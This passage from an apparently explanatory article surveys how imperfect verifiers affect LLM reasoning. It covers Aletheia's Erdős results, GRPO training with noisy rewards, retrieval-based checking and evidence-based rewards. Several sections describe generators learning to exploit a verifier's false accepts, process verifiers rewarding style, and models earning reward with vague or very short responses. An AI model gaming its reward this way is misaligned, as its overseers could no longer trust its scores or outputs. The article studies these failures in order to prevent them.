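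The precision ceiling depends on the ratio of t to f, so if extra checks reduce t faster than f, the candidate that passes is more likely to be wrong. This remains true even if the system generates new candidates until one passes, which Han suggests would avoid the loss in precision because false rejections would then only add computation. A sounder remedy, which Han also suggests, is to add a different kind of check, such as a tool or a model from another family, instead of running the same check again.

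### A field case: Aletheia and the Erdős problems

Google DeepMind's mathematics agent Aletheia provides rare evidence of how such a filter performs on questions with no reference answers. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) describe its three parts, all built on Gemini models, in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*. A generator writes a solution in ordinary language, a verifier checks it, and a reviser changes it if the verifier finds a flaw. The cycle continues until the verifier approves a solution or the attempts run out.

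In December 2025, the team ran Aletheia on 700 problems from a public database of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all of which the database listed as open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report what happened to them:

| Outcome | Problems |
|---|---|
| Given to Aletheia | 700 |
| Solution approved by the verifier | 212 |
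| Clear enough for people to mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct and answering the intended question | 13 |

Experts rejected 68.5% of the approved solutions that they could mark. Nine of the final 13 already had solutions in the literature. The other four seemed new, though two solved only part of a problem. The team judged that none of the four was substantial enough for a research paper by itself.

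The verifier may still have been fairly good. Leaving aside the 12 unclear cases, Aletheia returned no correct solution to 625 problems, and its verifier approved a flawed solution to 137 of these (22%). The error rate for a single check could be much lower, because the cycle allowed several drafts per problem. If the verifier accepted 5% of flawed drafts and the generator wrote five independent drafts, all flawed, the verifier would approve one 23% of the time.

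The difficulty of the problems probably matters more. Aletheia returned solutions to 29 of 30 olympiad-style problems, with 96% accuracy. On doctoral-level exercises, it answered fewer than 60%, with accuracy above 82%. On the Erdős problems, its accuracy was 31.5%. A verifier can produce a similar decline even if its accept rates stay fixed. With t at 0.9 and f at 0.2, precision is at most 95% when the solve rate is 80%, 82% when it is 50%, and 33% when it is 10%. This is only an illustration, because those solve rates are invented and the team used different versions of the underlying model. But it explains why a filter that works well on exercises can pass mostly errors on open problems.

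The filter saved the mathematicians from reviewing solutions to 488 of the 700 problems. They narrowed the 212 approved solutions to 27, which specialists then examined closely. Nobody graded the outputs for the other 488 problems, so we don't know how many correct solutions the verifier rejected.

Most of the remaining effort went to problems other than faulty logic. Fifty of the 63 technically correct solutions answered a reading of the problem that Erdős hadn't intended, often a trivial one. Searching the literature took the longest. Experts also disagreed about whether one solution was correct. Four out of five accepted Aletheia's first solution to problem 1051, but the fifth thought its appeal to "standard comparison theorems" was too vague. They still disagreed after discussing it.

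### What has changed since

Two newer versions of Aletheia did better in February 2026 on FirstProof, a set of ten research questions that mathematicians had solved but not yet published. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that both versions returned solutions to the same six questions and none to the other four. Majorities of the experts accepted four of the first version's solutions and five of the second's. Together that is nine out of 12, compared with 63 out of 200 on the Erdős problems, though the samples are small and the questions were different.

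The team also named a preferred solution for each question, and a majority of experts accepted each of the six. However, the researchers used their own expertise to choose between the two versions, so this result doesn't measure the verifier alone.

A flawed proof can survive more than one check. After Aletheia's own verifier had approved the solutions, Gemini reviewed each one again under a separate prompt. Gemini classified the first version's answer to question 7 as fixable and revised it. Experts found the revised proof critically flawed because it relied on a property that holds only under a finiteness condition the proof hadn't established. The same review did remove a wrong solution to question 3.

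Other systems filter more strictly. *QED* (2026) describes an open-source system whose verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs in one configuration. A low acceptance rate doesn't guarantee high precision, since most of the accepted proofs could still be wrong. But the system produced complete, original solutions to five of the 18 research projects the team tested it on.

The larger change in mathematics has been a move to formal proofs, which a program called Lean checks step by step. Lean's false-accept rate for the theorem as stated is effectively zero, so the precision ceiling is 100% and further sampling continues to help. *Eureka* (2026) describes how an agent in the AlphaProof Nexus study resolved nine open Erdős problems this way. A basic loop alternating between a language model and Lean solved the same nine but cost more on the hardest. In August 2026, OpenAI released results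 from its Astra model on ten open problems, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that all ten came with Lean certificates.

Lean can't check whether the formal statement matches the question someone meant to ask. Aletheia correctly solved Erdős problem 75 as stated in the database, which had copied it accurately from one of Erdős's papers. Experts then discovered that Erdős had misstated the problem in that paper.

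## What happens when a flawed verifier is used to train the generator?

A verifier's mistake affects only one answer when the verifier is selecting among candidates, but it changes the generator when the verifier supplies the reward for training. The generator samples several solutions to each question, the verifier rewards some of them, and training makes similar solutions more likely. The generator then samples again with its new weights, so an error that earned a reward in one round becomes more common in the next.

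In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from an automatic check. Usually a program compares the final answer with a reference answer or runs generated code against tests, but in subjects such as medicine a language model often grades the answer.

### One false accept in a group of eight

A widely used training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each sample with the others for the same question. A sample's advantage is

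A = (r − mean reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group)

where r is 1 if the verifier accepts the sample and 0 if it doesn't. Training makes samples with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to its size.

Suppose the generator writes eight solutions, of which two are correct. The table shows how the advantages change if the verifier wrongly accepts one of the other six:

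| Samples | Advantage with a faultless verifier | Advantage with one false accept |
|---|---|---|
| Two correct solutions | +1.73 | +1.29 |
| The wrongly accepted solution | −0.58 | +1.29 |
| Five other wrong solutions | −0.58 | −0.77 |

Training now reinforces the wrong solution as strongly as the correct ones, and it reinforces the correct ones less than before.

The effect is worse on a question that the generator can't answer. If all eight solutions are wrong, a perfect verifier rejects them all, every advantage is zero, and the generator learns nothing. If the verifier wrongly accepts one, that solution gets an advantage of +2.65, and training on the question only reinforces that solution's error.

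### Why random errors mostly slow learning

Suppose a verifier accepts a wrong solution with probability f and rejects a correct one with probability m, whatever the solution looks like. A correct solution then earns an average reward of 1 − m, and a wrong one earns f. Subtracting the group's mean removes the part that both have in common, so what drives learning is the difference:

J = (1 − m) − f = 1 − f − m

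This is the true-accept rate minus the false-accept rate, which statisticians call Youden's index. Suppose 30% of solutions are correct, f is 0.2 and m is 0.1. The average reward is 0.9 for correct solutions, 0.2 for wrong ones and 0.41 overall, so correct solutions are 0.49 above the mean and wrong ones 0.21 below it. With a faultless verifier, those distances would be 0.70 and 0.30. Both have shrunk by a factor of 0.7, which is J. (GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which changes the size of the update but not its direction.)

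Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turned this into an equation for p, the probability of a wrong solution:

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, p falls towards zero. If J is zero, the rewards carry no information, and if J is negative, training makes the generator worse. Rad and colleagues conclude that as long as J is positive, noise changes how fast the generator learns but not where it ends up.

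But the delay can be long. With f and m both at 25%, J is 0.5, and the equation implies that cutting wrong solutions from 50% to 10% takes about 2.4 times as long as with a faultless verifier, and cutting them to 1% takes about five times as long. Training budgets are limited, so slower learning often means lower final accuracy. Gupta and Joshi report that in code-writing experiments by Rad and colleagues, a model trained without noise scored 20.8. At J = 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most of the errors were false rejects and 14.6 when most were false accepts, although in the theory the two kinds of error have much the same effect.

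Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers flipped all the rewards on 40% of the training questions, so that wrong answers to those questions earned the reward. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% without noise. With 50% flipped, where J is zero, it learned nothing, as the theory predicts. Flipping 40% probably did little harm because it rewarded all wrong answers equally and so favoured no particular mistake.

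Other models were less tolerant. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of rewards flipped, although J was still 0.4. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a generator, 44 used a Qwen model, and some Qwen results on this benchmark may be unreliable. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the related model Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Training on completely random rewards also raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 percentage points. Some of the apparent resistance to noise may therefore come from memorisation.

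The theory also assumes that a verifier's errors are independent, but they often aren't. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) examined 24,998 groups of eight answers that rule-based programs had checked. The correlation between errors in the same group was 0.53. By the formula that Kohli used for panels of judges, eight samples carry about as much information as 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53), or 1.7, independent ones. Averaging over a group therefore removes less noise than the group's size suggests, though some of this correlation may only reflect that certain questions are hard.

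### Why systematic errors can stop or reverse learning

A systematic verifier error depends on some feature of the solution. If the generator can produce that feature, it can learn to do so, and J changes during training.

Suppose that on one question 30% of solutions are correct, 1% contain an error that the verifier always accepts, and 69% contain errors that it always rejects. The verifier accepts 90% of the correct solutions. Its false-accept rate is 1 in 70, or 1.4%, so J is 0.9 − 0.014, or about 0.89. Training improves accuracy at first because the rejected errors become rarer. But as they disappear, the accepted error makes up a growing share of the wrong solutions. Once it is the only error left, the false-accept rate is 100%, J is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, and training favours the error over the correct solution. If the verifier accepted every correct solution, J would instead fall to zero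 and accuracy would stop improving.

In controlled arithmetic tasks that Gupta and Joshi describe, the generator learned to exploit some of the verifier's false accepts (wrong answers it marks as correct) but not others. One cut accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%, and another left it stuck at 64.3%. The generator didn't exploit a third, which the verifier rewarded only half the time. Occasional access to a trusted check helped, but preventing collapse required using it on every second training step.

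Training a generator against a flawed learned verifier can make the generator worse. In one study in the survey, a generator's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.11% to 31.16% after it was trained with a process verifier's score as its reward. In another, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared when researchers reworded the generator's solutions, so the process verifier had been rewarding their style as well as their logic. A third study found that judges that were at most 81% accurate left a generator worse than before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

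Some systematic errors don't spread this way. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied programming tests that accept some faulty programs but still have a positive J. The share of reward going to falsely accepted programs didn't grow in any of three model families, and Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy on separate tests was almost unaffected. But close to half of that reward went to programs with real bugs, which were concentrated on particular tasks, so an average over all tasks would hide them.

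### Wrong labels that match the generator's own mistakes

For hallucination, the most important case is a reference answer that contains the same mistake as the generator. Suppose the answer key was written by a model that dates the Empire State Building to 1930, so the key gives 41 instead of 42. The program compares answers correctly, but it rewards B and rejects A because the key is wrong. On this question the true-accept rate is zero and J is negative, and the generator can earn the reward by writing 1930, as it already tends to do.

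*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) tested this case in mathematics. Earlier research had trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own wrong answers and found surprisingly little harm. When Zhu and Kang checked 20 of these supposedly wrong answers, eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checking program had failed to recognise an equivalent form. They removed 16.4% of the data, which left 12,769 problems with labels that were almost certainly wrong.

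A model trained on these labels scored 9.0 percentage points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct labels, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on two sets of competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the right format. Yet its average reward during training was about two and a half times as high as with correct labels, because it was rewarded for answers it already tended to give. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop, in which the rewards reinforce the model's existing mistakes and provide little incentive to try other answers.

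The trained model did better than the untrained one with a single attempt, but its coverage was up to 6.1 points lower with more attempts. Training on its own mistakes had made it stop producing some correct solutions that it used to find occasionally.

Changing the training algorithm didn't solve the problem. With half the labels wrong, five improved algorithms remained 3.1 to 7.3 points behind ordinary training on correct labels. One that corrects for noise failed even when Zhu and Kang gave it the true error rates. Such corrections are designed for random errors, but the errors here depended on the question. Correcting the labels helped in a separate test on database queries. People had made errors in 62% of a sample of 600 training examples, and models trained on the uncorrected sample were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate than those trained on the corrected one.

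None of these tasks involved recalling facts, so applying this to hallucination is an inference. The inference is reasonable because the mechanism only requires the generator to already favour the wrong answer given in the label.

### Labels that the generator can and can't reproduce

*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides wrong labels by whether the generator can produce them. When the generator can't produce a wrong label, the label is inactive. Every sample then gets a reward of zero, so every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to training. Wrong labels that the generator can produce are active, and training reinforces the mistake whenever a sample contains it.

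They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems with different shares of wrong labels. For inactive labels they used text that the model was very unlikely to write. For active labels they used wrong answers that the model had just produced. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks and on three benchmarks of science and general knowledge:

| Share of wrong labels | Mathematics, inactive | Mathematics, active | Science and knowledge, inactive | Science and knowledge, active |
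|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% | 60.9% | 56.8% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 37.0% | 58.0% | 52.6% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% | 57.2% | 49.1% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 35.0% | 54.7% | 46.7% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% | 51.8% | 25.8% |

Before training, the model scored 24.8% in mathematics and 27.7% on the other benchmarks. With 90% inactive labels, the 80 correctly labelled problems were still enough to improve the model a lot, but with 90% active labels it ended up worse than it started. Between 30% and 70%, the type of label made little difference in mathematics but a clear difference in science and knowledge, which the training problems didn't cover.

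One result from Zhu and Kang seems to contradict this. When they used random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 as labels, accuracy fell below that of the untrained model, even though the model's answers should seldom have matched these labels. The rare matches may still have caused large updates, because Zhu and Kang used groups of 16, in which a single match has an advantage of +3.9.

Yang and colleagues also propose a remedy. They found that early in training, accuracy also rises on wrongly labelled problems, because what the model learns from the correct labels carries over. Their method therefore replaces a label with the generator's most common answer once that answer has been stable and its share of the samples is growing. With 50% active labels, this raised accuracy in mathematics from 35.5% to 41.9%.

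The remedy is unlikely to work when the generator consistently repeats the same factual error. Its theory assumes that the correct answer starts out more likely than the wrong label. If the generator usually writes 1930, its most common answer is 41, and the method would confirm 41 as the label or even replace a correct label with it.

### What filtered self-training leaves out

A verifier can also shape the generator by determining which examples enter its training data. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) analyses a system in which a small model answers each question and a verifier checks the answer. If the verifier rejects the answer, a stronger model supplies a replacement, and the small model later trains on the replacements.

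Suppose the small model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong and the verifier accepts 100 of those wrong answers. The training data contain corrections for the 300 errors the verifier rejected but none for the 100 it accepted. As the small model improves on the corrected errors, the uncorrected ones make up a growing share of its remaining errors. In self-training, the accepted answers also become training examples. If the verifier accepts all 600 correct answers, one in seven of these examples is wrong, and training on them teaches the model to repeat those errors.

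Rajput and colleagues tested this with a synthetic task, in which a simple classifier sorted inputs into ten classes and the verifier accepted every answer in one region. At the start, 33% of the answers the system returned were wrong. After eight rounds of training, 25% were wrong when the classifier trained on corrections alone, and 30% were wrong with self-training. With a faultless verifier, none were. The error rate fell even with the flawed verifier because some of what the classifier learned elsewhere carried over to the region the verifier couldn't check. The verifier's estimate of the error rate was under 5% because it left out the errors the verifier had accepted.

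The evidence for this lasting error is synthetic. When Rajput and colleagues tried the method on real language models, training on the corrections made the small models worse, so they couldn't observe what happens when the loop works. They did measure blind spots in real models. With GPT-4o-mini checking GSM8K solutions, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 12% for a generator with 0.5 billion parameters to 55% for one with 14 billion. In one training run, the verifier's estimate of the error rate stayed at about 3% while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%.

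### Do outcome rewards still improve reasoning?

Rewarding final answers reinforces some faulty chains, but it may still improve reasoning overall. Critics have argued that it only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already find, because the untrained model often solves as many problems when it gets enough attempts. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, reply that this comparison counts chains in which the untrained model reached the right answer by luck.

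Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, is the probability that at least one of K samples has both a right answer and a correct chain. If c of G samples meet both conditions, it is

1 − C(G − c, K) / C(G, K)

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from n. Suppose four of eight samples have the right answer but only two of those have a correct chain. For four attempts, ordinary coverage is 99%, while CoT-Pass@K is 79%.

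Wen and colleagues also argue theoretically that GRPO on average reinforces correct chains if they are more likely than faulty ones to lead to the right answer. Let α be that probability for correct chains and β the probability for faulty ones. Checking only the answer is a noisy check of the chain, with a true-accept rate of α and a false-accept rate of β, so α − β corresponds to J and must be positive. With α at 95%, the gap is 0.85 if a tenth of faulty chains reach the right answer and 0.45 if half do, as they might on yes-or-no questions. But β is an average. A faulty chain that always reaches the right answer, such as D, gets the same reward as a correct one, and the researchers acknowledge that training may reinforce such exceptions.

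On the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a mathematics competition, a version of Qwen2.5-32B trained by reinforcement learning had a higher CoT-Pass@K than the base model for every K up to 1,024. The 2025 problems are the stronger evidence because they appeared after the base model was trained. The benefit was less clear on MATH-500 and another competition set, and there was none on a set that included many physics problems. Even late in training, when nearly all answers to the easier training questions were right, a substantial share of the reasoning chains leading to them were still faulty.

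These results depend on the verdicts of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, which assessed each chain several times. The gap on AIME remained whether a chain needed one, most or all of the verdicts to be favourable to pass. The researchers also checked some of the hardest cases by hand. But repeated verdicts from one judge can all miss the same error, and Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers miss more errors when the generator is stronger. If this judge did the same, it would have overstated the trained model's advantage.

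### What happens to the verifier as the generator changes?

A verifier's accuracy before training is a poor guide to its accuracy afterwards. Gupta and Joshi cite a process verifier that became less accurate as reinforcement learning continued. They also describe a medical study in which a weak judge gave the generator credit for meeting new criteria. The share of this new credit that was wrong rose from 39% to 65% during training, while a stronger judge showed no such trend. In a third study, which used the generator's own majority answer as the reference, reward accuracy fell from about 80% to 48% within some 260 training steps while the average reward kept rising.

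According to the survey, the decline is unproven for verifiers that compare answers with a trusted reference, because most of the evidence comes from learned or self-generated rewards.

### Verifiers that keep learning

One response is to keep training the verifier on the generator's latest chains. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies this mathematically. A verifier receives chains one at a time, from any source, and predicts where the first wrong step is. An expert then gives the correct position, and the verifier updates. The paper's guarantees hold even if the chains change in response to the verifier, unlike those in the group's 2025 paper.

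The theory counts soundness mistakes, in which the verifier accepts a wrong step, separately from completeness mistakes, in which it rejects a correct one. The distinction matters because a generator can try again after a wrongful rejection, but it will build on a wrong step that the verifier has accepted.

Suppose one of a million possible verifiers is perfect. A learner that follows the majority of the verifiers still consistent with the expert's answers makes at most 19 mistakes, because each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining verifiers. A learner that must never accept a wrong step has to reject a step whenever any remaining verifier rejects it. In the worst case, each mistake eliminates only one verifier, so this learner makes 999,999 mistakes, all of them rejections of correct steps.

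Allowing even a few soundness mistakes greatly reduces this number. Balcan and colleagues show that a learner allowed one soundness mistake can limit its total to about 1,400 mistakes, and a learner allowed two can limit it to about 180. The reduction can be even larger when each possible verifier rejects a different single chain. The learner can then accept every chain until the expert reports an error, and that one mistake identifies the right verifier.

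The trained verifier can then guide a weak generator one step at a time. If each step has a 50% chance of being correct, a ten-step chain is correct only about 0.1% of the time. If a verifier checks each step, the generator can retry until one passes, and the system answers "I don't know" after too many failures. How often the system returns a wrong chain depends on the verifier's soundness mistakes, while completeness mistakes mainly make the system abstain more. This part of the theory assumes that the generator's weights stay fixed, though its next step may depend on the verifier's feedback.

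A verifier needs to be trained on its own interactions with the generator, because its mistakes affect what the generator writes next. Suppose the verifier wrongly rejects the date 1931, and the generator responds by inventing a source for 1930. An expert would have accepted 1931, so records of the generator working with the expert would never contain the invented source. Balcan and colleagues prove that, for some generators, a verifier trained only on such records must either reject many correct steps or accept far more wrong ones than a verifier trained on its own interactions.

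All these guarantees require an expert who can label the chains that the generator actually produces.

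## Does evidence from outside the model solve the problem?

A verifier can use a search engine instead of an expert to check a date. If it never learned when the Empire State Building opened, it can look it up. The verifier that Guan and colleagues tested did much better with Wikipedia passages than from memory. A logic solver or a proof checker can similarly check a derivation. Both kinds of evidence help a great deal, but a language model usually still has to read the page or translate the claim into logic, and it can get that wrong.

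### Asking the model again

*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) describes an early method that uses no outside sources. The model drafts a response, writes questions that test the facts in the draft, answers them, and then revises the draft. In the paper's example, a draft lists Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. When asked separately where she was born, the model correctly answers Chicago, so it removes her from the list.

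The researchers used Llama 65B, a large open model of the time. When it listed people with a given profession and birthplace, about 17% of its names were right, but it answered about 70% of the separate questions correctly. The best version of the method cut the average number of wrong names per list from 2.95 to 0.68, but it also cut the average number of right names from 0.59 to 0.38. In biographies, the share of facts that an automatic checker could support rose from 55.9% to 71.4%.

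The method worked better when the model couldn't see its draft while answering the questions, probably because it couldn't copy its own mistakes. This fits the earlier finding that models often recognise their false claims in a new session. But asking the questions separately only recovers facts that the model has learned. In the biography test, Perplexity's search-based system scored lower overall, at 61.6%, but did better on very rare facts.

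### How retrieval-based verification works

Retrieval-based verification replaces the model's second answer with a document:

1. A language model splits the chain into claims that make sense without the surrounding text.
2. A program searches the web or a document collection for each claim.
3. A language model judges whether the passages support the claim, contradict it or do neither.
4. A rule combines the verdicts. A strict rule rejects the chain if any claim fails, while a graded rule returns the share of claims that pass.

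Applied to candidates B and D, the procedure should give these verdicts:

| Candidate | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| B | The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889 | Supported |
| B | The Empire State Building opened in 1930 | Contradicted (1931) |
| B | 1930 − 1889 = 41 | Correct arithmetic |
| D | The Eiffel Tower opened in 1887 | Contradicted (1889) |
| D | The Empire State Building opened in 1929 | Contradicted (1931) |
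| D | 1929 − 1887 = 42 | Correct arithmetic |

A strict rule rejects both B and D. D is easier to catch because it contains two false claims, while B contains one. If the checker detects each false claim 80% of the time, independently, it accepts B 20% of the time and D 4% of the time.

In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) built a system of this kind called ReasonDiag. Their example is very close to B. The question is how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025, and the chain gives the launch year as 1992 instead of 1990. ReasonDiag first uses a language model to link each sentence to the earlier sentences it relies on. It then searches the web for evidence on the factual claims and uses the logic solver Z3 to test whether each conclusion follows from its premises. The search has to find the error in this example, because the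 subtraction 2025 − 1992 follows from the false date and would pass the solver's test.

With the links between sentences, a reader can trace whether an error reached the answer or the model corrected it along the way.

The researchers tested ReasonDiag on 13 chains with 1,171 checkable sentences, using GPT-5 for the language-model steps. It found 80.1% of the wrong sentences, but only 30.6% of the sentences it flagged were wrong, which is about 180 false alarms for every 80 errors found. When simply asked whether each sentence was wrong, GPT-5 found 65.8% of the errors, and 43.2% of its flags were correct. A system that threw out every chain ReasonDiag flagged would throw out most long chains, including many sound ones.

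Some of the false alarms are deliberate. ReasonDiag flags a factual claim if the sources conflict or if it finds no sources, and the solver rejects a step that relies on even a small unstated assumption. ReasonDiag's designers wanted it to miss few errors and leave the final judgment to a human reader.

### Where retrieval goes wrong

The first step, splitting the chain, can lose information. If the chain says "It opened in 1930" and the splitter copies that sentence without the building's name, the sentence is useless as a search query. The model has to restore the name from the earlier text, and it may choose the wrong building.

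A judge can also misread a correct source. Construction of the Empire State Building began in 1930, and construction of the Eiffel Tower began in 1887. A judge that mistakes the start of construction for the opening could take a page with those years as support for B's false date or for one of D's.

If the search finds nothing about a claim, the system must still accept or reject it. Rejecting all such claims would exclude many obscure but true facts, as the checker in Gekhman and colleagues' study may have done, while accepting them would let through any made-up claim that no page contradicts.

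False sources are harder to deal with, because language models learn from the same web that the checker searches. If many pages give the same wrong year, the generator may have learned the error there, and the search may confirm it. A verifier from another model family wouldn't help, since it would read the same pages.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval*, by Haque, Mehdi and colleagues (2026), shows that errors can persist after several rounds of checking. Their system, built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, first answers from memory and scores its own confidence. If the score is too low, it searches trusted sources on the subject, and then the wider web if those don't help. It discards irrelevant pages, writes a new answer and checks each claim against the evidence. If the answer still scores too low after both searches, the system apologises and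 gives no answer.

On 650 questions from five benchmarks, a larger model acting as judge usually preferred this system's answers to those of Llama alone. The system won 83.7% of the time on questions about who held a position in a given period and 78.0% on questions about global statistics. But it still answered questions that rested on a false premise. If someone asks when the second tower of the Empire State Building opened, a search will return accurate pages about the building and its opening date, and each claim in the answer may have support even though there is no second tower. Haque and colleagues suggest checking whether a question is answerable before searching.

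The design is also weak against shared misconceptions. The system skips the search when the model is confident, so it may never look up a firmly learned false date. Larger models would probably handle false premises better, but they can be confidently wrong too.

### Using retrieved evidence as a reward

Using search during training can also improve a model that later answers without it. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used retrieved documents to compute rewards for two reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, during reinforcement learning. A response earns 1 if the documents contradict nothing in it and 0 otherwise. "I don't know" therefore earns 1, whereas it would earn 0 if only correct answers were rewarded.

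The researchers took real user requests that called for factual responses and saved up to ten web pages for each. During training, a keyword search picked the eight most relevant passages for each new response. Qwen3-32B, a larger model from the same family, then compared the whole response with the passages in one pass. This was two to four times as fast as extracting and checking each claim separately.

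Researchers compared this all-or-nothing reward with VeriScore, a graded reward based on the share of claims that the evidence supports. Under a graded rule, a response with nine supported claims and one false claim scores 0.9. Adding ten trivial but true claims raises the score to 0.95, even though the false claim remains. Under the all-or-nothing rule, both versions score 0 because of the false claim, so padding doesn't help.

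The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. Supervised training used the most factual of eight responses to each request, and preference training used pairs of more and less factual responses. AlpacaEval, one of the ten skill tests in the last column, measures how often a judge prefers the model's responses to open-ended requests.

| Training | Wrong claims in long responses | Wrong answers to short questions | AlpacaEval | Average of ten skill tests |
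|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Supervised training | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 | 61.2 |
| Preference training | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| Reward for general quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| Graded reward (VeriScore) | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| All-or-nothing reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

The graded reward reduced hallucination in long responses almost as much as the all-or-nothing reward, but it damaged their quality much more because the model learned to write vague statements that were hard to get wrong. With the all-or-nothing reward, the average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6. Scores on mathematics and programming tests rose slightly. Qwen3-4B showed a similar fall in hallucination, and its average skill score slipped from 58.7 to 58.2.

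The skill results are a little less independent than they look, because the researchers monitored these tests during training and stopped if any score fell by more than 10%. The drop in hallucination is more convincing, because the error rate also fell on the test of long responses, which required evidence to support each claim. That requirement matters because the reward penalised only contradictions, so the model could have learned to make claims that no document mentions.

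### Why the model doesn't always say "I don't know"

"I don't know" always earns the full reward, so a model that cared only about the reward would never answer anything. A second term in the training objective prevents this by penalising the model for moving away from its original behaviour. In theory, the best response to the combined objective is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(r/β)

where r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.001, the value for Qwen3-8B, responses that earn 0 all but disappear, while the others keep their relative proportions.

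Suppose the original model answers one question correctly 40% of the time, says "I don't know" 1% of the time and is otherwise wrong. Ideal training would make it answer correctly 98% of the time. On a second question, the original model is right 0.1% of the time and says "I don't know" 5% of the time, so ideal training would make it decline 98% of the time. Real training falls well short of this, because the model can't identify exactly which of its answers to new questions are wrong. Still, according to the formula, it should decline mostly where it used to fail. When the penalty was too weak, the researchers found that the model earned its reward by writing very short, uninformative responses.

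On PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, and GPQA, the set of graduate-level science questions, the paper's percentages for Qwen3-8B imply the following results per 1,000 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA before training | 204 | 712 | 84 |
| PopQA after training | 180 | 268 | 552 |
| GPQA before training | 488 | 500 | 12 |
| GPQA after training | 442 | 283 | 275 |

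By declining to answer some PopQA questions, the model lost 24 right answers and avoided 444 wrong ones. On GPQA it lost 46 and avoided 217, so it gave up more right answers for each wrong one avoided. When the researchers told the model to guess, its accuracy was almost the same as before training (20.6% on PopQA, compared with 20.2%). This suggests that it learned few new facts, if any, from the documents, and mainly learned to recognize questions it couldn't answer correctly. Even so, it was wrong on 60% of the PopQA questions it still answered.

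### Do models use what they find?

A model with a search tool may reason without using the results. *Beyond Correctness* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) examined models trained to search while reasoning, using reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer. A stronger model judged whether the reasoning after each search drew on the retrieved text. By this measure, Search-R1, one of the best-known such systems, used the text 68.5% of the time on simple factual questions and 56.4% on questions that combine several facts. Another system, DeSA-7B, used it 25.5% and 16.0% of the time, but answered almost as many questions correctly.

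To change this, the researchers developed VERITAS, which adds two small terms to the reward:

R = EM + 0.05 × F₁ + 0.02 × F₂

EM is 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer. F₁ measures whether the reasoning is faithful to the retrieved text, and F₂ whether the final answer appears in the reasoning. The weights are small because larger ones shifted training away from getting the answer right. For the same reason, training included the faithfulness terms only after the first pass through the data.

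Judging F₁ with a large model would have been too slow, so the researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model to imitate Claude 3.7 Sonnet's judgments. Its verdicts matched one researcher's on 91 of 100 examples.

Average faithfulness to the retrieved text rose from 0.734 to 0.853 on three sets of general questions, but only from 0.349 to 0.356 on 2Wiki, a set of questions that require several linked facts. Average accuracy across all seven sets rose from 43.1% to 44.5%. The same 14-billion-parameter model supplied the reward and measured the improvement in faithfulness, so part of that gain may come from learning what the model scores highly.

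A faithful chain can also be false. If the retrieved page wrongly gives 1930, the chain repeats the error. VERITAS makes a chain easier to audit, because a reader can trace a wrong date to the page it came from, but it doesn't check whether the page is accurate.

### Bringing logic to ordinary text

Feng, Weir and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCoT*, tried to give ordinary reasoning chains the kind of check that mathematics has. Their system uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet to translate each step into first-order logic, a formal language for statements about objects and their properties. The solver Z3 then compares the step with everything established so far:

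1. If the step contradicts what came before, it fails.
2. If it follows from what came before, it passes.
3. If neither is true, the language model looks for missing premises in the question, the source document or common sense. The step passes if it follows once these are added, and otherwise it fails as ungrounded.

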